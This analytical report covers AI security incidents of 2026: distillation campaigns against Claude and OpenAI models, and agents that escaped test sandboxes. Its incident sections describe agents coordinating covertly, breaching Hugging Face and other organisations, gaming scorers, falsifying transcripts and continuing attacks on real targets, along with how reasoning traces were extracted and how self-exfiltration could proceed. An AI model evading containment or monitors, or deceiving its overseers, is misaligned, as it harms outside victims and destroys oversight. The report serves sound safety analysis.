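A model with no customers cannot leak through a partner's account, and no outsider can collect its answers by buying access. But its weights are still stored on machines that someone could break into, and Anthropic's security still does not cover attacks by states. As one extra precaution inside the company, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in places with better controls. It had not given the model the full set of tests that come before a public release.

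### What Anthropic gained and whom it had to trust

The clearest benefit of restricted release was the nine weeks it provided between the Mythos Preview system card and the public release of Fable 5. Partners used that time to look for flaws, and Anthropic used it to prepare safeguards for the general public. How much safer this made the world depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners repaired and how many users installed the repairs. A published repair can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

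Such a head start also ends when someone else offers a comparable model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* contends that the open-weight GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5, though Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

Restricting a model also leaves its developer with fewer users to watch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one, a case of distillation, involved the less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions would produce this pattern if they worked, but the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected, and Mythos models had far fewer users.

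Monitoring users requires records, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic caught several attacks made through stolen customer accounts or keys only by comparing requests over time, so it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data may keep those terms with Mythos 5.2, its strongest hacking model, until the company has a system that can monitor requests stored on customers' own machines. Until then, Anthropic may have the least evidence about how these customers use the model.

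The risk of a leak also grows with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider use its access, and that these failures are independent. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With 200 it is about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and partners that share a supplier could fail together, but even a careful company should expect a leak if it has enough partners.

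The known leak came through vendors that helped Anthropic train and evaluate its models, not through a Glasswing partner. These vendors had hired their workers under their own rules. Anthropic also relies on outside firms to run safety tests, and it traced a separate set of incidents to a misconfigured environment at one of them. A company that wants to restrict a model therefore has to count its suppliers among those who can reach it. Anthropic could have limited the April incident by taking the ordinary precaution of giving each vendor a key that worked only for the model its staff were supposed to use.

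## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, doesn't require the weights, and an ordinary customer account may be enough. A company can cut off outsiders who use a leaked key by revoking it, but a rival that has already trained its own model on the answers keeps what that model learned.

### From answers to a new model

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher" model. The copying firm collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and sends them to the teacher. It discards wrong or garbled answers and trains the student on the rest.

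The training software adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability *p* that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. It does this by minimising the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, that token's term in the sum drops from 2.3 to 0.7. A student can learn more from each token if the training also uses the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives, but a seller can withhold those and return only text.

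Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in 2024, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate and rework them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples. Qwen was already a large working model, so the answers improved it but did not replace its original training.

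Distillation is better at passing on selected skills than at copying a whole model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. The original model's safeguards don't carry over either. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help the new model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers it is trained on contain little about those subjects.

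Firms that copy a model particularly want its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that recent models write out before they answer. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, but the trace also contains the false starts and corrections that led to it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore hide the full traces and show customers summaries.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much the full traces add. The company trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, giving some copies the exact traces and others only what a customer sees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the students with exact traces usually did better at first. After further training, they stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computing power tested, and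 with less they fell behind. OpenAI concluded that hiding traces can limit the spread of hacking skills. The result only partly supports this, since it also means a firm can gain a lot by training on the visible answers alone.

### Why a seller cannot close the route

Egress limits and sealed hardware protect a model's weights, but the company still has to send out the answers its customers pay for. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that distillation therefore gets around companies' investment in weight security. An answer that helps a programmer is usually also a good training example. A company could make its answers shorter or vaguer, but its honest customers would get worse answers too.

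A developer can refuse to sell to rivals, and Anthropic does not serve customers in China. Proxy services, called transfer stations in the trade, get around this by opening thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards and forwarding other people's requests through them. The legal barrier is also low, because distillation is not illegal in itself. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered the Chinese firms' conduct a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contractual violation.

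Even perfect identity checks would not stop the trade in conversation logs. Some proxy services and other intermediaries save their users' exchanges with American models and sell them. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on such logs. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), this route is much harder to block because the original users may be legitimate. The developer sees a customer asking ordinary questions, and the copying firm never has to contact the developer.

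### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five. The daily averages below divide each campaign's volume by its length in days, assuming that the campaigns dated May to July lasted all three months.

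| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

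These totals are a poor guide to how much each company learned, because the companies used Claude in different ways. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer, which it did. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

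According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers believed they were using its Kimi model but received Claude's answers. Forwarding requests gave both companies realistic prompts at no extra effort, but part of their traffic to Claude served customers rather than training. It also exposed those customers' secrets, including live credentials for a Russian government database, to an American company. Xiaomi replayed its customers' past sessions through Claude, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

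Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns its full reasoning only as a coded reference, which later requests can use to continue the same work. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into readable text. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then made wider use of the few tricks that worked.

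Anthropic finds such campaigns by looking for irregular activity and shared metadata across accounts, and it uses classifiers to look for requests meant to extract a model's reasoning. It then tries to trace the whole network of accounts to one organisation. It linked the earlier MiniMax campaign to the company through request metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

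Only one case in the September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It was apparently Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to another American developer's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. It chose those models because its staff judged that they had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy the restricted Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

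Fable's safeguards therefore protected only Fable. Zhipu could still look for similar skills in other developers' models, so a developer's lead in a dangerous skill depends partly on how well its competitors protect their models. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US testing centre rated Zhipu's GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date.

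### Who is making the accusations

Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has a commercial interest in government action against them. Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. The same applies to OpenAI.

OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a campaign in July 2026 to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity. OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked, and it was not sure that a single group was behind the whole campaign.

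The US government makes stronger claims than either company. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The agencies may have intelligence that the companies lack, but they are part of a government that is competing with China and considering sanctions.

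China's Commerce Ministry said on 27 July that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). It pointed to Chinese companies' long investment in basic research and said that American companies also distil Chinese models. In talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions White House claims that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Anthropic's report offers little support for those claims, because the only case in it that involves Fable appears to be Zhipu's.

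Other evidence supports parts of the American account. The documents Reuters reviewed came from Chinese institutions and openly describe training on American models' answers, though they don't establish that anyone used fraudulent accounts. Independent security researchers also showed that the method of recovering hidden reasoning worked. They gave a strong model's encrypted trace to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not repeat the attack after the companies responded. Chinese developers' use of American models' answers and the vulnerability of hidden traces are therefore well established, but the evidence for the volumes and for who ran particular campaigns comes mainly from the accusers.

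### Making stolen answers less useful

Because Anthropic can't withhold its answers, it tries to make them less useful for training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology. The 16,000 requests OpenAI counted would barely meet the transcript threshold even if all of them had worked. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 15,000 times the threshold, so a defence that only limits how many transcripts an attacker collects would have to block almost every exchange.

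Anthropic's main measure against copying is to show summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning, which it has done since Opus 4. It later extended this to connector text, the remarks an agent makes between tool calls, such as why a test failed and what it will try next. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, shortens and paraphrases any such remark of 50 to 500 tokens. Customers can still follow the work, but a student model has less of the original reasoning to imitate.

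To measure the effect, Anthropic acted as the copying firm and trained base models, which have not gone through post-training, on transcripts from its live service. Models trained on the protected transcripts clearly improved less on coding and hacking tests, while the biology results were mixed. The test is sensible because it measures how much a student model gains instead of how different the text looks. But it uses Anthropic's training methods, and a rival could find better ones. Researchers elsewhere have trained models to reconstruct useful reasoning from answers and summaries.

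Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. By mid-July, the rewriting of connector text seems to have covered only Fable 5, while the largest campaigns that summer targeted Opus models. A bug also weakened the rewriting on one service for a few days after the launch.

### What changed in the autumn

By October Anthropic was more confident. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as calling the system "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

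The new methods mostly restrict what users can do with hidden reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that new API accounts can no longer change the earlier part of a conversation with certain models. Such changes were a common way to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning trace. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read traces from newer ones. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

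Efforts to prevent copying also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but for a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly flagged, and some of those customers may have to pay for an answer they never got. Anthropic has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of traffic from the networks involved.

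The 90 to 99 per cent reduction is in reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform, and nobody outside the company has audited the figure. Distillers may have moved to other developers' models, as Zhipu did. The remaining extraction may also be enough for distillation. If a campaign of Alibaba's size shrank by the same proportion, 1.5 to 15 million exchanges would be left, far more than the 10,000 in Anthropic's definition.

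OpenAI reported a larger improvement in November. In its automated tests, attackers recovered the reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who wanted 10,000 traces would need about 18,500 attempts against the old system and 5 million against the new one. But a real attacker would do what the unnamed company did with Claude, and run many cheap trials to find one of the rare methods that work.

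There is some confirmation from China. According to unwire.hk, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the news site 36Kr that getting data that used to take one attempt may now take ten, which matches the lower end of Anthropic's estimate. Someone in the AI data business thought the new defences might hurt Chinese developers more than limits on chips do. Both sources are anonymous and 36Kr's article has since disappeared, but the sources had no obvious reason to flatter American companies.

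### How long a lead lasts

Late in 2026, China's best models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so this gap also roughly measures how long a proprietary model stays ahead of what anyone can download. Early that year, Bengio and colleagues similarly estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind.

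The average lag can mislead about a particular skill. 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to match Mythos, which Anthropic had introduced in April, so the lag would be longer than six and a half months. Yet in August the commentary on Anthropic's Risk Report already described GLM 5.3 as equal to Mythos 5 in capability. The two judgements may reflect different tests. A company that wants to know how long a dangerous ability will remain exclusive has to measure that ability directly.

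Getting access to the teacher probably accounts for little of the delay. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The rest of the delay comes from collecting and cleaning answers, training the student and preparing it for release. A company can lengthen the delay by withholding a model from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then earns little from the model.

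It is much clearer that Chinese developers use distillation than how much of their progress comes from it. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, calls the size of the transfer unclear. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs. This is credible because, according to 80,000 Hours, most leading AI researchers worldwide took their first degree at a Chinese university, and DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips. But the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, so a gap of only half a year would be surprising if Chinese developers had no outside help. Both explanations are probably partly right. The counts of exchanges can't show how much each contributed, because nobody outside the companies knows how well the same models would have done without those exchanges.

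The autumn defences offer a rough test of how much the Chinese firms rely on distillation. If it is the core of their strategy, as the American agencies believe, their models should fall further behind during 2027, but if their own research matters more, the gap should hardly change. The result will be hard to interpret because Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales to China on 16 November, and a shortage of chips could also widen the gap.

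## Models that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lost control of models they were running or testing. The models, acting as agents, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers. The largest case was OpenAI's, in July.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how well two models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data on the target machine. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers because they would have hidden what the models could do.

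One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained this model to persist with long tasks and work with other agents.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox and believed this isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents needed software packages for their work, and many sandboxes got them from the same internal service, so their isolation depended on that service's security. The service had flaws that nobody knew about, and it gave the agents a route to the internet and a place to leave each other messages.

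### Two months of warning signs

In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on the shared service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and staff investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it without the flaw the agents had used. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

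Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents found another way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which appeared related to hacking tests.

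Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and connected the two cases. This was nine days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the shared service.

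OpenAI had enough alerts to catch the problem earlier, but the people who received them treated each as a separate technical fault, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests had all the information. Fixing the flaw also gave OpenAI false confidence, because thousands of persistent agents were likely to find another.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their work and written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the improvised message board, and about 700 of those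 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they were supposed to use did not allow a working attack. The 198 tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests made up 22 per cent of the set of 898, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR reached this view because the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, and their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags and to reject any cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

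METR's explanation is better supported because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. It also implies that the problem is harder to fix, since a company can keep answer keys off the internet much more easily than it can remove everything that might contain a clue about how it scores its tests.

METR had so much material to investigate that it relied heavily on AI tools it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI selected the data and could redact the report, although METR says the report lost no undisclosed information important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

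The two reports also differ on whether the agents successfully falsified their records. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR examined. If they are not, a monitor that relies on an agent's transcript could miss part of what the agent did.

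### How training can encourage this

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to rewards during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Earning a reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

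Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show how often such behaviour would occur on real networks.

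### Anthropic's cases

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest of the six runs dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

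Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a live internet connection, so these models did not have to break out. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the attack might be real, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic cautions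 that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). A month later, it said they also reflected two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better, because a wrong setting explains how the models reached the internet but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

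On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a fourth case involving Claude. It said Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

### The September incident and the wider count

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after strengthening its defences. A research model in training got past the network restrictions because of a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. A lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

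| Date in 2026 | Setting | Time to discovery | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's internal hacking tests, with safeguards reduced | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Code run on 41 Hugging Face machines; four private repositories taken |
| April to July | Anthropic's hacking tests in an outside firm's environment, with safeguards off | Up to about three months; found on 24 July | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious package run on 15 systems |
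| Reported 4 August | UK AI Security Institute test of Mythos 5, with safeguards off | Not published | Unauthorised actions on the internet |
| 20 September | OpenAI training run | Minutes, but two more hours to stop it (alleged) | Model reached a public chatbot |

AI companies have disclosed only some of these incidents. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in a complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The complaint also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

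### An agent with an insider's access

An agent that does research inside an AI company needs some of a human researcher's access. It can run code on the company's machines, use internal services and often reach systems that outsiders can't. If it goes beyond its task, it already has an insider's access, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard partly excludes insiders from the attackers it covers. Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" alongside the theft of weights.

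The worst outcome would be self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control. The model would have to reach the weights in a readable form, send out a very large file, find a computer with enough AI chips to run it, and keep that computer available.

The July incident raises the most concern about the first of these steps. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A skilled intruder might use those credentials to interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI does not report that the agents did so, or that any of the secrets gave access to model weights.

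OpenAI's report describes no loss of weights, but it does not explicitly rule one out. After the incident, the company moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. This precaution suggests that OpenAI no longer considered the original locations secure enough. Anthropic rules out self-exfiltration in its three cases. Its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so those cases provide little evidence of how well its weights would be protected from an agent inside the company.

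There is less evidence for the later steps. OpenAI's agents did move data secretly, including a 731-megabyte file that they brought into the company's test environment. A 1-terabyte model would be about 1,400 times as large, and agents would have to move it out, past any limit on outgoing data. Running the copy would then require expensive hardware. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get the money for a phone number and failed, but agents that can take over another company's machines might not need money.

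In all of these cases, the agents also had no apparent reason to copy themselves. OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their scores, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This makes deliberate self-exfiltration less likely for these models, but an agent could still take weights to help with its task. For example, OpenAI's agents believed that another model would judge their work, and an agent that wanted to predict the verdict could have used a copy of that model.

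An egress limit should slow an AI agent as much as it would a human thief. Two-party approval is more vulnerable, because hundreds of agents have already cooperated to get around restrictions. If a company lets AI agents approve one another's requests, the second approval may add very little, so a person should give the second approval for access to weights.

### How much the missing safeguards explain

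Most of these tests ran without the safeguards of released products, and both companies argue that those safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts it checked.

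This is somewhat reassuring for customers, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs this many agents. If it had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, or possibly fewer, because the agents relied on one another's discoveries.

The result is less reassuring for weight security. To find out what new models can do, a company has to run them with reduced safeguards, and it does this on its own premises before it knows how they behave. So the least restricted models are often the ones closest to its weights, unless it keeps its test machines completely separate.

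### What the companies changed

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, in an "offline world" with stored web pages, a search index and a message board. The company has also isolated risky work more strongly, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This addresses the two-hour delay alleged in September.

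The September incident was an early test of the changes OpenAI made after July, with mixed results. If California's account is right, detection took minutes instead of days, but the isolation failed and nothing stopped the run automatically. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that OpenAI has since tested its isolation by telling agents to break out, and they succeeded. In another test, agents exchanged secrets without any network connection. The company fixed several of the flaws it had found and extended its monitoring to cover that kind of communication, but acknowledges that some danger remains.

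Offline training also limits agents, because they learn useful skills from the real web. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully and training systems difficult and expensive to isolate. Even so, Anthropic moved to offline training in early October, according to TecnoAndroid.

Anthropic had already added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to verify that a sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution. It also asks them to tell a model not to access the internet, rather than that it has no access, because a false statement that it had no access contributed to the July cases. To protect its own systems, Anthropic gave fewer accounts standing access to machines that hold model weights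 and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Much of this internal work began in April, before the incidents came to light, but it did not cover tests run by outside firms.

Anthropic's first results are encouraging, but they come from its own automated checks. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of the sandbox to reach forbidden resources. It also found that models had used several configuration errors, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

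Outside confirmation will take longer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agents first learned to use the shared service as a message board in this kind of training. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developer.

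## Commercial incentives for and against security

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 to repair the systems that had failed to contain their models. A company that does this leaves expensive chips idle or gives them less urgent work, and its next model comes out later. Part of the benefit goes to other people, such as the owners of computers its agents might have attacked. A company's willingness to pause depends on how much of the benefit it keeps and on what its rivals do in the meantime.

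### What a company loses when someone steals its model

A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its model's weights even if no law requires it. It recovers the cost of training by selling something nobody else can offer. If the weights appeared on a public site, anyone with enough chips could run the same model and pay only for the computing. Corporate customers who had trusted the developer with confidential code might leave, and an insurer could raise the developer's premium or refuse to renew the policy.

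How much money a company loses when its model is stolen depends on who steals it. A competitor might use the model to win customers. An intelligence service that runs it in secret takes no customers, and if the company never learns of the theft, neither its clients nor its insurer will react. The company may therefore lose less money to an intelligence service than to a competitor, even though the intelligence service could do more harm.

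The companies' conduct is consistent with this. OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek released a competing model, and Anthropic turned away paying traffic to keep rivals from distilling its models. But distillation was also the threat both companies could see in their own records, so commercial motives may not fully explain their conduct.

### What protection costs

Security takes staff and computing power. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing for the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of that used for the inference being monitored. At that rate, a company that spent $5 billion a year on monitored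 inference would spend about another $1 billion on the monitoring.

Delay can be one of the largest burdens of tighter security. Researchers work fastest when they can run new code, connect tools and use a model without waiting for approval, but the same freedom would help an attacker. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, but then had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume.

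Growth adds to the cost of security because a company that sells more needs more data centres, cloud providers and outside vendors, and has to trust all of them. It also has more internal work to check, so a security team that stays the same size falls behind. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. When it reviewed the environments in use, it flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

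### A measure that society would buy and the company would not

Suppose a measure lowers the yearly probability of theft by Δ*p* and costs *C* a year. If a theft would cost the company *L*, a company that cares only about profit buys the measure when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

The total loss to society, *S*, includes harm to people outside the company, which economists call an externality. The measure is worth its cost to society when Δ*p* × *S* > *C*.

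In the following illustration, the measure lowers the probability of theft from 10 to 4 per cent a year.

| Billions of dollars | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if someone steals the model | 20 | 100 |
| Expected loss avoided each year (6 per cent of the loss) | 1.2 | 6 |
| Yearly cost of the measure | 3 | 3 |
| Net result | −1.8 | +3 |

The company declines a measure that would leave society $3 billion better off. It would buy the measure if it stood to lose more than $50 billion from a theft, because 6 per cent of $50 billion is $3 billion. A government could make up the difference with a subsidy of a little over $1.8 billion a year, or make the company liable for more of the harm. Liability is limited, however, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

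The gap between the company's saving and society's widens when thefts stay secret. If the company lost $20 billion only when a theft became public, and only one theft in five did, its expected saving would drop from $1.2 billion to $0.24 billion. Society would still save $6 billion if the secret thefts were as harmful as the public ones.

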